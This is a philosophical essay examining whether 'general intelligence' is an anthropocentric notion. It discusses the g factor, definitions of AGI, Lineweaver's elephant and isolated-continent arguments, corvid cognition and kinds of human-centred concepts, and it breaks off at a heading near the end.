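# Is general intelligence a human-centred notion?

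## What general intelligence means and what the objection says

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones the learner was not born equipped for. Humans are the usual example, and people who defend this choice tend to cite achievements such as flying to the Moon, writing sonnets and building computers, since no other animal has done anything similar. The objection is that this list reflects what humans care about. Another species ranking minds would make its own list, and humans might rank low on it.

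The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam make a bold version of the objection in *What is intelligent life?*. In the familiar story they retell, a single trait, intelligence, took humans from hand-axes and beads to farming and writing, and eventually to Nobel Prizes and the Moon. They argue that no such trait exists. In their view, humans have given one name to a mix of abilities that helped their own ancestors, and now judge other species by a standard based on human success. They ask whether the peacock mantis shrimp, which sees an enormous range of colours and strikes its prey with great force, would be impressed that we can beat it at checkers.

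Critics object to judging animals' intelligence by human problems, and examples of this are easy to find. A researcher named Arden told the magazine Discover that the bees of a hive work together on an intelligent solution to bee life, but that nobody would say they might figure out how to get to the Moon. That is no doubt true, but it judges bees by a problem they don't have.

Critics differ in how much of the concept they reject. Holm and Banerjee (2024), in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, argue that current conceptions of intelligence are anthropocentric, and they expect that studying biological and artificial systems together will give a more sober view. A better concept could meet their objection. Desmond and Haslam call intelligence primarily a synonym for humanness, which leaves little to improve. The computer scientists Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the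 universality of cognitive tests*, use the name "intelligence anthropocentrism" for the common claim that the very notion of intelligence is a human construct aimed at humans.

### Learning what was not built in

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares judge general intelligence by how much a mind learns rather than how much it knows. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a bee builds its hive by instinct, but nobody is born knowing how to build a moon rocket. Human ancestors never dealt with rockets, so natural selection could not have written the skill into their genes. Mice learn too (they can find their way through a maze), but humans learn stranger and more complicated things, and put the pieces together better. On this account, generality comes in degrees, and "humans have general intelligence"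 is shorthand for saying that they have much more of it than other known animals.

This changes the role of the Moon landing. The objection applies directly to anyone who cites it as a glorious deed. But it can also be cited as evidence that a brain shaped by life on the savannah can learn orbital mechanics, and that claim about learning would hold even if spaceflight were pointless. A critic can still reply that humans chose which kinds of learning to count. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot answer with a measurement, since they admit that there is no mature formal theory of generality and that they cannot say how to quantify the challenges and environments a mind copes with.

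Part of the difficulty lies in the word "domain", which here means a class of problems that people treat as one area of ability, such as navigation or chess. *Distances between cognitive domains*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, treats two domains as separate if it is possible to learn to reason well about at least one of them without knowing about the other. Blue cars and red cars are not separate domains by this criterion, because almost anything that helps a driver to predict or handle a blue car also works for a red one. Car design and aeroplane design are harder to classify, and researchers disagree about how close an AI system that is good at designing cars would be to learning to design aeroplanes.

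Arbital's criterion for separate domains has the advantage of not relying on the names humans give to school subjects. But whether two domains count as separate depends on the kind of learner, because the criterion is relative to the class of algorithms that do the reasoning. Two subjects that a human has to study separately might be a single subject for a mind that works differently. Anyone who ranks minds by the number of domains they can learn therefore has to specify which kind of learner is used to count the domains.

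### The g factor

Psychologists have long used the phrase "general intelligence" in a different sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds. He proposed a single underlying factor, g, to explain this. The modern calculation starts with many people's scores on many tests, takes the correlation between each pair of tests, and finds the single weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, this sum typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in humans. Researchers still dispute whether g is a real cause inside the brain or only a summary of the scores.

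The outcome of that dispute hardly matters for the present question, because g describes differences within a group. If every pair of tests in a set of K correlates to the same positive degree r, the general factor's share of the variation is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. This share does not depend on how well anybody did on the tests or on the variety of things they could have learned. If all members of a species could learn ten thousand domains equally well, there would be no differences to correlate and therefore no g, even though the species would be extremely general.

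Krakauer provides a real example using AI systems, with language models as the people and standard AI benchmarks as the tests. Across 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, the general factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, far more than in humans. It would be odd to conclude that the models were more general than humans. The share is high partly because, as he notes, early models were bad at everything and later ones good at everything, which pushes all the correlations up. He also ran the calculation on four benchmarks for successive groups of models. The factor's share was 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 per cent for those released from September 2024 on, although the later models were more capable. The last group contained only four models, so the size of the drop means little, but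 it illustrates how the general factor can weaken while the abilities themselves grow.

IQ scores have the same limitation. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that an IQ score, by definition, measures a person's performance relative to a larger group, and that testers set the group's average at 100. If all humans became twice as quick to learn overnight, the average would still be 100 once testers updated their tables. Researchers have looked for a g factor in other animals, including mice, but finding one would not show whether mice or humans can learn more.

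### Human level and artificial general intelligence

Human-level performance is a degree of ability, and a system can reach it without being general. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess better than nearly any human but could not play checkers. A pocket calculator is an even clearer example. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* describes early AI systems as concentrating on a single task and sometimes performing it near or above human level. Generality can also increase in small steps while remaining well below the human range. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, later broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games. It was more general than Deep Blue but still could not do everyday errands such as fetching milk from a shop.

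A mind could also be general and below human level, if it could learn an immense variety of subjects and was slow or mediocre at every one of them. No such mind is known, but all the evidence about highly general minds has so far come from humans, which makes it easy to mistake the human level of skill for part of the concept of general intelligence.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an artificial system with general intelligence. Many definitions of AGI refer to humans, although the phrase itself does not. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, counts an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature, start from a definition of AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive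 tasks that a human can do". Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence*, finds defining AGI by human performance intuitive, but anthropocentric and hard to quantify.

Human-level intelligence is hard to quantify partly because it is a single point only if abilities rise together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that in AI they mostly will not. A system may be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another, and even within one domain it may combine remarkable insight with errors that few humans would make. We can only say whether such a system is at human level on a particular task.

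### The ability to solve everything

No mind can solve every problem, and general intelligence does not require it. Unaided humans cannot play chess as well as the best programs or control eight arms independently, as an octopus does. The octopus example comes from Erika Johnson's University of California article on the Nature comment. Chen, the comment's lead author, told her that people often expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, which no individual human can do.

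An object with no mind can hold the answer to a problem that would defeat any general mind, so having the answer is little evidence of intelligence. For example, someone could pick a long random string of characters and publish only its hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the string but, as far as cryptographers know, infeasible to reverse. A slip of paper with the string on it would then hold the answer to a problem that nobody except the person who picked the string could solve.

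A mind that can learn five thousand subjects is much more general than one that can learn five, even though neither can learn everything. So the fact that everyone fails at something does not show that there are only specialists of different kinds, or that the word "general" is empty.

### Anthropocentrism and anthropomorphism

People in this debate confuse anthropomorphism with anthropocentrism. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits to something that may lack them, as people who lived near volcanoes did when they took eruptions for the work of moody gods. Anthropocentrism is treating human interests, abilities or ways of thinking as the standard for judging other things. The objection to general intelligence is that the notion is anthropocentric.

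People can make both errors when they judge the sea otter, which uses tools. An observer who sees an otter use a tool may assume that it can also count, plan ahead and recognise itself in a mirror. Desmond and Haslam explain that this is tempting because these skills develop together in growing children, so in a human one of them is good evidence for the rest. The same may not be true of an otter, and assuming that it is overrates the animal, which is anthropomorphism. Another observer may commit the error of anthropocentrism by rating the otter lower because it cannot count, without asking whether counting is of any use to an otter. Correcting the first error does not correct the second, since a scientist may be careful to credit animals with no more than they can do and still rank them by how many human skills they have.

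### What a neutral standard would have to be

A neutral standard is the opposite of an anthropocentric one. It ranks minds the same way whichever species applies it. A human and a whale might never agree on whether an elephant smells better than a mouse, but they would have to agree on which is heavier, because weight is a neutral standard in this sense.

A standard can easily be neutral without measuring intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Any species could do that count and get the same result, but hardly anyone would accept it as a measure of intelligence. So an answer to the objection needs a standard that is both neutral and recognisably about intelligence. The second condition is difficult because humans judge whether it is met.

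A biased standard is also a deeper problem than a biased test. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who uses pictures may underrate them. The experimenter can correct this by keeping the task and presenting it differently. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo base their idea of a universal test on this principle, with one abstract task and a different interface for each kind of subject. But giving the rat a fair chance at the task does not show that the task was worth setting, so a better interface cannot correct a biased standard.

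Researchers have typically compared other species' cognition with that of humans, as the British Psychological Society's *What’s so great about human intelligence?* observes. If no neutral standard exists, "Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice" would mean only that chimpanzees are more like us, which is true and perhaps useful. *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from the same website as the moon-rocket argument, maintains that minds with different skills can still sometimes be compared. If one sister composes better music and the other writes better novels, it is not obvious who is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, it seems silly to insist that they are equally smart. This is a good argument as long as nobody has padded the list of two thousand, but the critics question whether humans have padded it in their own favour.

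*A Definition of AGI* proposes an "AGI Score" for machines, from 0 to 100 per cent, based on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people, with 100 per cent standing for AGI. The systems it scored in 2025 fell short of 100 per cent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes this to an uneven profile, in which the systems were strong in domains that depend on knowledge but had critical deficits in more basic functions, above all in storing long-term memories. Such a score measures how far a system is from a well-educated adult, so it measures distance from general intelligence only if general intelligence is the same thing as the abilities of such an adult.

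The same score can mean different things for a person and a machine. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small computer program that did relatively well on many IQ tests. A child with the same results would probably do well at school, because the tests have long predicted children's school performance, but the program's results didn't show that it could do schoolwork.

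## The argument that great achievements are great only by human standards

Written out in full, the objection to ranking minds by Moon landings and sonnets has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans rank themselves above other animals on the strength of certain achievements.
2. They picked those achievements because they value them.
3. Another species would draw up another list, and that list would give another ranking.
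4. No neutral standard decides between the lists.
5. So "general intelligence" means closeness to human interests.

Premises 1 to 3 are about lists and the people who make them. Premise 4 is a much broader claim, because it rules out every standard anyone might use to check the lists. The oldest version of the argument does not include Premise 4.

### Horses, cats and dolphins

Around 500 BC the Greek poet and philosopher Xenophanes wrote that Ethiopians give their gods snub noses and dark skin, while Thracians give theirs red hair. He also wrote that if horses and oxen had hands and could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses and oxen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as probably satirical.

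Xenophanes was mocking people who gave gods human bodies, but his reasoning also applies to standards of intelligence. If every kind of animal would choose itself as the model, the fact that humans choose humans is no evidence that they chose well. Xenophanes still thought there was a god to describe, even though he considered people's portraits biased. *A Systematic Xenophanes* (2013) sets his mockery beside other fragments in which he describes one greatest god, unlike mortals in both body and thought. In a fragment translated in *Xenophanes of Colophon*, he holds that the gods did not reveal everything to mortals at the start, but that mortals who inquire find out better in time.

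Michel de Montaigne raised the same kind of doubt about his cat in the "Apology for Raymond Sebond", one of his sixteenth-century *Essays*. When he plays with her, he asks, who knows whether she is amusing herself with him more than he is with her? The question is only a reminder that the account of the game comes from the human player. It gives no reason to think that the cat is the cleverer of the two.

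Douglas Adams made a joke of the argument in his novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979). Humans in the novel think they are cleverer than dolphins because they have invented the wheel, built New York and fought wars, while dolphins have only played about in the sea. The dolphins think they are cleverer than humans for the same reasons. Both species agree that humans built New York but disagree about whether that was clever, so no further fact about New York could settle the dispute. This comes close to premise 4. But Adams sides with the dolphins, who learn that the Earth is about to be demolished and leave in time. Readers laugh because they can see, by their own standards, that the dolphins were cleverer.

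### Greenfield, Dennett and Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in an article that human-level AI would probably lead to AI above the human level, and then to systems as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published commentaries on the article. Writers on AI have since cited one of the commentators, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, for the objection that such arguments rely on a human-centred notion of intelligence.

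Greenfield (2012), in *The singularity*, offers Chalmers some "reality checks" from neuroscience, but the objections that others report from her commentary differ from the argument from human standards. Awret's (2012) *Introduction*, the guest editor's survey of the contributions, reports that Greenfield argues that the brain is non-computational and that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, his reply to the commentators, takes her main worry to be that AI will lack understanding. He answers that his argument never equated intelligence with information processing and works just as well if "intelligence" means understanding. Someone who objects that a machine would lack understanding is setting a high standard for intelligence, while the argument from human standards is about whether any such standard applies beyond humans.

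Chalmers attributes this argument to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote the commentary *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012). As Chalmers reports it, Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so machines that quickly surpassed us on it would still matter enormously. He adds that his argument may also hold on a less anthropocentric measure.

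Chalmers's first answer works for his purposes, but it concedes most of the critic's point, since it defends the importance of the measure while giving up its neutrality. His second answer would be stronger if he named the measure. Dennett's complaint, as Chalmers presents it, is still much weaker than the claim that "general intelligence" means only closeness to human interests, because the complaint that a measure distorts intelligence depends on there being something to distort.

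### Elephants and the history of noses

Charles Lineweaver, a cosmologist at the Australian National University, introduced the elephant example to the argument in *Paleontological Tests* (2007). He argues against the belief that evolution tends to produce human-like intelligence, which he calls the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the 1968 film in which humans lose the power of speech and apes take their place, with rifles and farms. The belief matters to people who search for radio signals from other planets, because the search looks more promising if animals everywhere tend to get smarter.

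Lineweaver asked Frank Drake, who conducted the first search for extraterrestrial intelligence, for his best evidence. Drake pointed to the steady growth of brains in the fossil record. The planetary scientist Carl Sagan had similarly argued that it is better to be smart than stupid. The biologist Ernst Mayr replied that bacteria, fungi and plants had never become smart, and that intelligence had evolved in only one of more than 28 major groups of animals, or possibly two if octopuses and their relatives count. Sagan answered that microbes had evolved smartness, because they were our ancestors. Lineweaver explains that this missed Mayr's point, which was about the microbes that split off from our line and kept evolving for billions of years without becoming intelligent.

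The fossil evidence came mainly from Harry Jerison, who spent decades measuring the skulls of living and extinct animals. His encephalisation quotient, or EQ, is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. The expected figure comes from a curve fitted to a whole group of species, and an average living mammal has an EQ of 1. Jerison plotted EQ for groups of vertebrates over the past 200 million years, and the highest line on the plot rises towards humans.

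Lineweaver replies by doing the same for noses. He defines a "nasalization quotient" as nose length divided by body length and plots it over the same 200 million years. Elephants score highest, their ancestors' noses get shorter the further back one goes, and evolution seems to have been heading towards the trunk all along. He admits that the plot is crude and meant only to make a point. Interviewed by Mullen (2008) in *Revisiting The Science Behind Planet Of The Apes*, he imagines an elephant that looks back over this history, sees how useful a bigger nose has been, and wonders whether a big nose would be useful to everyone.

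The elephant's mistake is to choose which trait to plot after seeing which one became extreme. A feature that is extremely large today almost certainly got that way by growing, so its history will show a rise whether or not evolution favours it in general. Suppose that a lineage has 20 traits and each drifts at random, independently and as likely to shrink as to grow, so that the total changes follow a bell curve centred on zero. The largest of the 20 changes will still, on average, be a rise of about 1.9 standard deviations, and anyone who plots only that trait will see a trend where there is none. Lineweaver gives the example of human olfactory lobes, the parts of the brain that deal with smell. They are extremely small, so a plot of their size in human ancestors would seem to show that evolution favours smaller ones.

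He also objects that some lines in Jerison's plot stand for one species and others for thousands, which gives the few that rise far too much weight. Most lines that branch off from the human one stay flat afterwards, except those for dolphins, birds, and the hoofed animals and carnivores. EQ is also a doubtful proxy for intelligence, since it can rise because the body has shrunk. Clemson News, in *Clemson researcher and team believe intelligence not based on brain size*, describes a *Science Advances* study which found that dolphins reached their high ratio partly by getting smaller, whereas elephants' bodies grew and their brains grew even more.

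This argument damages the idea that evolution aims at us, but it does less damage to the idea of general intelligence. Lineweaver's elephant is right that elephants have the longest noses, and a species with no nose could confirm it by measuring. The nasalization quotient and the encephalization quotient are both neutral standards. The example casts doubt on the reason for choosing one neutral quantity over another and calling it progress.

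### The test from isolated continents

Lineweaver also proposes a test. Continental drift isolated New Zealand, Madagascar, India, South America and other land masses for long periods, so evolution ran more or less separately on each. He argues that if animals tended towards human-like intelligence, those in some of these places should have evolved in that direction. According to his interview with Mullen, the brain growth that separates humans from the other great apes took 2 to 3 million years, and the land masses were isolated for 10 to 30 times as long. South America was isolated for about 100 million years. Lineweaver defines human-like intelligence as the ability to build radio telescopes, and no species that evolved on these land masses developed it. He thinks zoologists would say that the smartest animals there are no closer to it than they were 50 million years ago.

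His timescale is too short, because the 2 to 3 million years cover only the evolution from ape to human. An island without apes would first have to evolve something comparable to an ape, which took far longer in our own line.

South American monkeys also moved further in a human direction than Lineweaver allows. *Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) reviews fossil and living monkeys using a version of EQ that corrects for family relationships. The ancestors of the American monkeys scored about 1. Spider monkeys and capuchins now score between 3 and 4, as most apes do, and they reached those scores independently of apes. Capuchins also have traditions of tool use. South America was not a completely separate experiment, because the monkeys' ancestors probably crossed from Africa, but Lineweaver can discount these changes only by treating telescopes as the sole measure.

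Six land masses are also a small sample. If each had a one in ten chance of producing a telescope-building species, there would be about a 53 per cent chance that none of them did, so that result is hardly surprising. If each had an even chance, the figure would be less than 2 per cent. The test is therefore strong evidence against the view that human-like intelligence is almost bound to appear, but it does little to show whether such intelligence is fairly rare or extremely rare.

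Lineweaver's students sometimes suggest that every species is on the way to human-like intelligence and humans got there first. He finds no sign of that on the isolated continents. But the first species to get there might also keep others from doing so. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) raises the possibility that Earth would have had at least two closely related species with human-like intelligence if something had not prevented them from coexisting. Neanderthals are the obvious candidate for the second species. Lineweaver grants that the first animals with heads might have stopped other animals from evolving heads, though he thinks this would be hard to establish.

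### Crows and apes

The main reply to Lineweaver is that something like ape intelligence did evolve twice. Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009), in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, review the case for corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays. Western scrub-jays remember what food they hid, where and how long ago, and use this to recover perishable food before it spoils. New Caledonian crows trim twigs into hooks to pull insect larvae out of holes. Other experiments suggest that corvids plan ahead and take account of what another bird can see.

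The lines leading to birds and mammals separated about 280 million years ago, and their brains have quite different structures, with cells in layers in mammals and in clusters in birds. Seed and her colleagues compare this to the differences between wings. Birds, bats and pterosaurs all evolved flight, but a pterosaur's wing hung from one long finger and a bat's hangs from four, which shows that their wings evolved separately. Biologists call the separate evolution of similar traits convergence. If crows and apes think in similar ways, the difference in their brains suggests that those ways of thinking also evolved separately.

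Lineweaver answers that the animals in such cases were never very independent. Species that evolved eyes separately did so over roughly 500 million years, after sharing ancestors for about 3,500 million, so their lineages were separate for only about 12 per cent of their history. By the same arithmetic, the figure for crows and apes is about 7 per cent. Crows and apes inherited the same kinds of nerve cell and many of the same genes for building a brain, so it isn't surprising that evolution used them in similar ways.

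Crows and apes share an evolutionary history that aliens would not, so there is good reason to be wary of drawing conclusions about aliens from their resemblance. But the resemblance is real even if shared genes explain it. Someone can therefore accept the point about shared genes and still cite crows as evidence that intelligence is more than a name for what humans are like.

Mussini extends the reply beyond crows. He finds large brains, tool use and flexible problem-solving in several lines of monkeys and in dolphins, parrots and elephants, nearly all of them dating from the last few tens of millions of years. Elephants' relative brain size rose about tenfold from an early relative that lived around 35 million years ago, so Lineweaver's elephant could have plotted relative brain size as well as nose size and found that both had increased. These cases also avoid the selection effect behind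 the original plot. Any creature that asks about intelligence must come from a line in which intelligence evolved, but nothing guarantees that it evolved in other lines. Chalmers uses octopuses in the same way, but warns that the issue is not clear-cut.

According to Mussini, cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the improvements of the last, has appeared only once. Telescopes depend on it, so Lineweaver and Mussini can both be right about the record, since Lineweaver is counting telescopes and Mussini is counting the abilities that come before them. Mussini also expects that humans will not be the last species on Earth to build a civilisation, but a step that has happened only once is weak evidence for that forecast.

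What crows and apes have in common is also uncertain. Seed and colleagues find that they solve problems with similar speed and flexibility, but say that much remains to be learned about the mental processes involved. A crow could reach the same answer as a chimpanzee by a different process. The researchers also looked for feats that people had until recently thought uniquely human, so any convergence they found was bound to be on human-like abilities. The crow is good evidence that those abilities need not come from a primate brain, but it would be better evidence against the strong form of the objection if someone had chosen the abilities without thinking of people.

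### How far premises 1 to 3 hold

Premise 1 describes much everyday talk and some scientific definitions. Lineweaver, for example, defines intelligence as the ability to build radio telescopes, for the practical reason that they are the one sign of intelligence astronomers can look for from Earth. As a test of minds, though, this definition gives odd results, because nobody had a radio telescope until the twentieth century, and no one supposes that human brains suddenly improved when the first was built. Lineweaver also remarks that dolphins have no hands, live under water and might not be interested in radio telescopes even if they were clever enough to design one. Achievements depend on bodies, inclination and what earlier generations left behind, so they are at best a rough guide to ability.

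Other rankings don't use achievements, so Premise 1 does not describe them. Jerison ranked animals by relative brain size, and Yudkowsky and Soares rank them by how much they can learn.

Premise 2 combines two complaints. People may have chosen the things on their list because they admire them, or because humans are the best at them. Lineweaver makes the second complaint about EQ, which he says people single out because humans have the highest. Both reasons seem to play a part. Nobody has proposed sprinting as a measure of intelligence, although humans admire speed, and cheetahs are faster than humans. Nor has anyone proposed having small olfactory lobes, a trait for which humans stand out but which they don't admire.

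Still, a list made by humans does not always favour humans or their nearest relatives. Mussini reports that whales and dolphins have matched or beaten monkeys and apes on some problems that require memory or judging one's own knowledge. When researchers found that crows make hooks, they raised their opinion of crows instead of deciding that hook-making no longer counted. Even if premise 2 were always true, the motive for choosing a standard would not show whether the standard is accurate.

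Premise 3 is easy to prove if any list is allowed, because every species is unusual in some way and so ranks first by some quality. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) offers a more serious rival standard, the survival of lineages. The longest-lasting lineages have lacked general intelligence, which by this standard is one of evolution's least successful strategies. The paper grants that this does not prove general intelligence is harmful.

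But ranking lineages by survival does not produce a rival ranking of their *intelligence*. The paper has to define general intelligence and decide which lineages lack it before it can compare how long they lasted. It accepts the usual view of which lineages are intelligent but disputes whether intelligence is worth having. Similarly, an elephant that ranked animals by nose length would not be contradicting anyone who ranked them by what they can learn.

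Premise 3 threatens the concept only if the rival list consists of mental abilities, and such lists are possible. Some corvids have to remember thousands of places where they have hidden food that spoils at different rates. A jay that ranked minds by this skill would probably put jays near the top and humans some way down. So the premise holds even when the lists are limited to mental abilities, but it does not show how much they would disagree. Two lists may differ over who comes first and still both put ravens above earthworms. Nobody has a jay's or a dolphin's list to compare, so we can only guess how many pairs of animals the lists would rank differently.

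### The only species that draws up rankings

Humans wrote all of these rival lists. Xenophanes had to imagine horses with hands before they could draw, and Lineweaver imagined an elephant that can review its ancestry and generalise from it. Real elephants, as far as anyone knows, do not compare species at all. A defender of the usual ranking might say that humans have shown themselves to be the most intelligent species because only they can draw up a ranking.

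It is circular to cite the ability to compare species as evidence of human superiority. Comparing species is another thing that humans do and care about, like writing sonnets, and the critic is asking why such things should count. A defender of elephants could reply that only elephants can lift a log and pick up a peanut with the same nose.

The fact can support an argument that is not circular. To rank species by any quality, an animal must identify the quality, keep it in mind while comparing very different creatures, and apply it to ones it has never met. A species that could do this would have a fair amount of what humans call general intelligence, whether or not humans admired it. The other animals that rank species in these stories are therefore all rather like us in at least this respect, but they need not value it. An elephant able to draw Lineweaver's chart could still choose to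 rank species by their noses, so the fact that ranking requires intelligence does not settle which quality to rank by.

Even if humans are the only judges of intelligence, they can often recognise abilities greater than their own. Edge's *The Singularity* recounts an exchange in which the writer challenged John Lilly, who studied dolphins, on how he could call them more intelligent than humans: "Who would know it, except us?" People know that dogs have a better sense of smell because dogs find things that people cannot, and they can check this without smelling anything themselves. If dolphins kept solving problems that we could not, and we could see that they had solved them, we would have the same kind of evidence about their minds.

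### The weak conclusion and the strong one

Premises 1 to 3 need some narrowing, but the narrower versions support the weak conclusion that the list of human achievements is not a neutral measure of intelligence. The strong conclusion is that there is nothing neutral to measure, and that "intelligent" is a term of praise humans apply to whatever resembles them.

Two hotels on opposite sides of a valley might rank the local mountains differently by how fine they look from their terraces. Neither ranking would be neutral, but the mountains still have heights that guests from both hotels could agree on. Rankings can also differ when they reflect only taste, so disagreement does not show whether there is also a fact to agree on. Similarly, a human list and a jay's list could conflict because there is no fact about which mind is more generally intelligent, or because neither list measures it well.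 Only premise 4 rules out the second explanation.

In his interview with Mullen, Lineweaver moves from the weak conclusion to the strong one. He says that every species has its own type of intelligence, shaped by its surroundings and its genes, and that it is wrong to think of intelligence as something generic. His evidence concerns how often human-like intelligence has evolved, which is a separate matter from whether it can be measured. His own example shows this, because only elephants have an elephant's trunk, but anyone can measure its length. Finding that human-like intelligence is common would not prove him wrong either, since telescope builders on a thousand planets might all share the same narrow talents.

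A single good standard would refute premise 4. The main candidates are breadth of learning, success at one's own goals, power over the world, and performance averaged over all possible problems. Anyone defending the strong conclusion must find fault with each of them or give a general reason why a standard devised by one species can never be neutral.

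## Whether a concept formed by one species can describe something real

Humans will have devised any standard we use to compare minds, but that alone doesn't make a standard biased. Humans also devised the concept of density, and gold is denser than lead whichever species measures them. A critic who wants to reject every standard without examining each one has to explain how the concept of intelligence is human-centred in a way that the concept of density is not.

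### Four ways to be human-centred

A notion can be human-centred in four ways. It can be human-centred in origin, because humans came up with it, or in subject, because humans chose that part of the world to talk about. It can have a human yardstick, if people measure things by comparing them with human bodies or human performance. Or it can be human-centred in content, if the conditions for a statement using it to be true involve humans. All our notions are human-centred in origin, but they differ in the other three respects, as "visible light", "foot", "poison" and "weed" show.

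The term "visible light" covers electromagnetic waves roughly 380 to 750 nanometres long because those are the ones human eyes detect. Nothing special happens to the waves at either limit, and bees see some ultraviolet light that we can't. Yet an alien without eyes could still measure how much of a lamp's output falls within that range. People can therefore make true claims about a subject they chose for human reasons, but they go wrong if they mistake it for the whole, like someone who thinks the sun gives off only visible light.

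The foot began as the length of a human foot, but it measures a length that exists independently of humans. Everest is higher than K2 in feet or metres, because changing the unit doesn't change the order, though changing the test may. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a blog post, describes a thought experiment in which the Wright brothers are given a "Fly-Q" test, standardised on the average pigeon, that measures wingspan and manoeuvrability. A helicopter has no wingspan and would do badly on it, because the test measures resemblance to a pigeon rather than flight.

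Some psychologists have come close to accepting a Fly-Q for minds. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that "intelligence is what the tests test". If nobody can say what the tests measure except by pointing to the tests, they have no independent property to measure, whereas the foot measures length.

Whether something is a poison depends on the organism, although speakers usually leave the organism out. Dogs can die from an amount of chocolate that a person could eat safely, so "Is chocolate a poison?" has no answer until someone says for whom. Once the organism is specified, the answer is a matter of fact, and a toxicologist from another planet could find out what is poisonous to humans without being human. If a dog and a human argued about whether chocolate was poison, they would not be disagreeing, since one would mean poisonous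 to dogs and the other poisonous to humans.

Whether a plant is a weed depends on what people want. A poppy is a weed in a wheat field and a flower in a garden, and examining the poppy won't show which. An alien could learn which plants are weeds by asking farmers, but it would be learning partly about farmers. Even so, many weeds share traits such as rapid growth and huge numbers of seeds, because plants with these traits do well in ploughed soil. The concept can therefore lead botanists to something real, even though it depends on human wishes.

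The critic's strong conclusion, that there is nothing neutral to measure, follows only if the concept's content is human, so that "intelligent" means "good at what humans care about". Humans would then be bound to come first, but elephants would come first under a definition based on what elephants care about, and the two rankings would not contradict each other. A human yardstick is dangerous mainly because people who forget, or never knew, what they were measuring with it can come to treat the yardstick as what "intelligent" means.

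### Judging a concept by where it came from

Amanda Rees, a historian of science, argues in the magazine Noema that intelligence is partly a product of particular historical circumstances, not simply an objective, measurable characteristic. In her account, the modern idea of intelligence as a capacity for orderly, rational problem-solving appeared in Europe. The eugenicist Francis Galton and others led people to regard this capacity as innate and to use it to sort populations into hierarchies. She thinks the idea reflects the lives of elite European men, and doubts that their servants, slaves or wives would have described human nature in the same way.

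The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring that an idea is false from how it arose. Galton introduced the statistical idea of correlation. His views on breeding do not make it less accurate, and researchers now use it for purposes he never thought of, including criticising intelligence tests.

An idea's origin can still be a good reason to check it, but finding its errors requires examining what it describes. Rees does some of this too. She points out that people rank African chimpanzees above South American capuchin monkeys, which are inventive users of stone tools, and she attributes this to the chimpanzees' closer resemblance and kinship to us. If she is right, the ranking is mistaken, and it would be mistaken whatever the concept's origin.

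People can also correct a concept after they have formed it. The concept of temperature came from how hot or cold things feel to human skin, which is a poor guide. On a winter morning an iron railing feels much colder than a wooden bench, although a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The concept no longer depends on human sensation. Whether intelligence could be measured in a similarly independent way depends on what intelligence is, and there are at least four views about that.

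### A cluster with a common cause

Gold is what philosophers call a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. Every gold atom has 79 protons, which explains why all pure gold melts at the same temperature. Intelligence has no such simple defining property, but neither do tigers. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many kinds, including biological species, are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some common cause. Most tigers have stripes, four legs and a taste for meat because they share ancestors and breed with each other, though an animal can lack one of these properties and still be a tiger.

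Intelligence might be a cluster in this sense. Memory, planning, learning and flexible tool use could tend to occur together because one or a few mental processes make them all possible. The cluster would then not be specific to the species that first noticed it. This view also has the merit of being testable, since it implies that finding one of these abilities in a new animal should make the others more likely.

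The best objection comes from Desmond and Haslam, who say that the traits we recognise as intelligence occur together almost exclusively in modern humans, and that our ancestors acquired them at very different times. Tool use and cultural behaviour go back to the last common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees, about 7 million years ago. Sharp stone tools date from about 3.4 million years ago, and some kind of speech from between 2 million and 500,000 years ago. The cluster may therefore be just a list of traits that one lineage happened to acquire.

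The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because each ability could have made the next one more useful, and the traits would then belong together despite arriving separately. The claim that they occur together only in humans is more serious, but crows count against it, since they make tools, remember well and apparently do some planning. Correlations between test scores will not settle the matter. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain, critics of research on g have shown that many causal arrangements other than a common cause could produce the same pattern of scores. Researchers also dispute whether other animals have a g factor at all.

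### Description and praise

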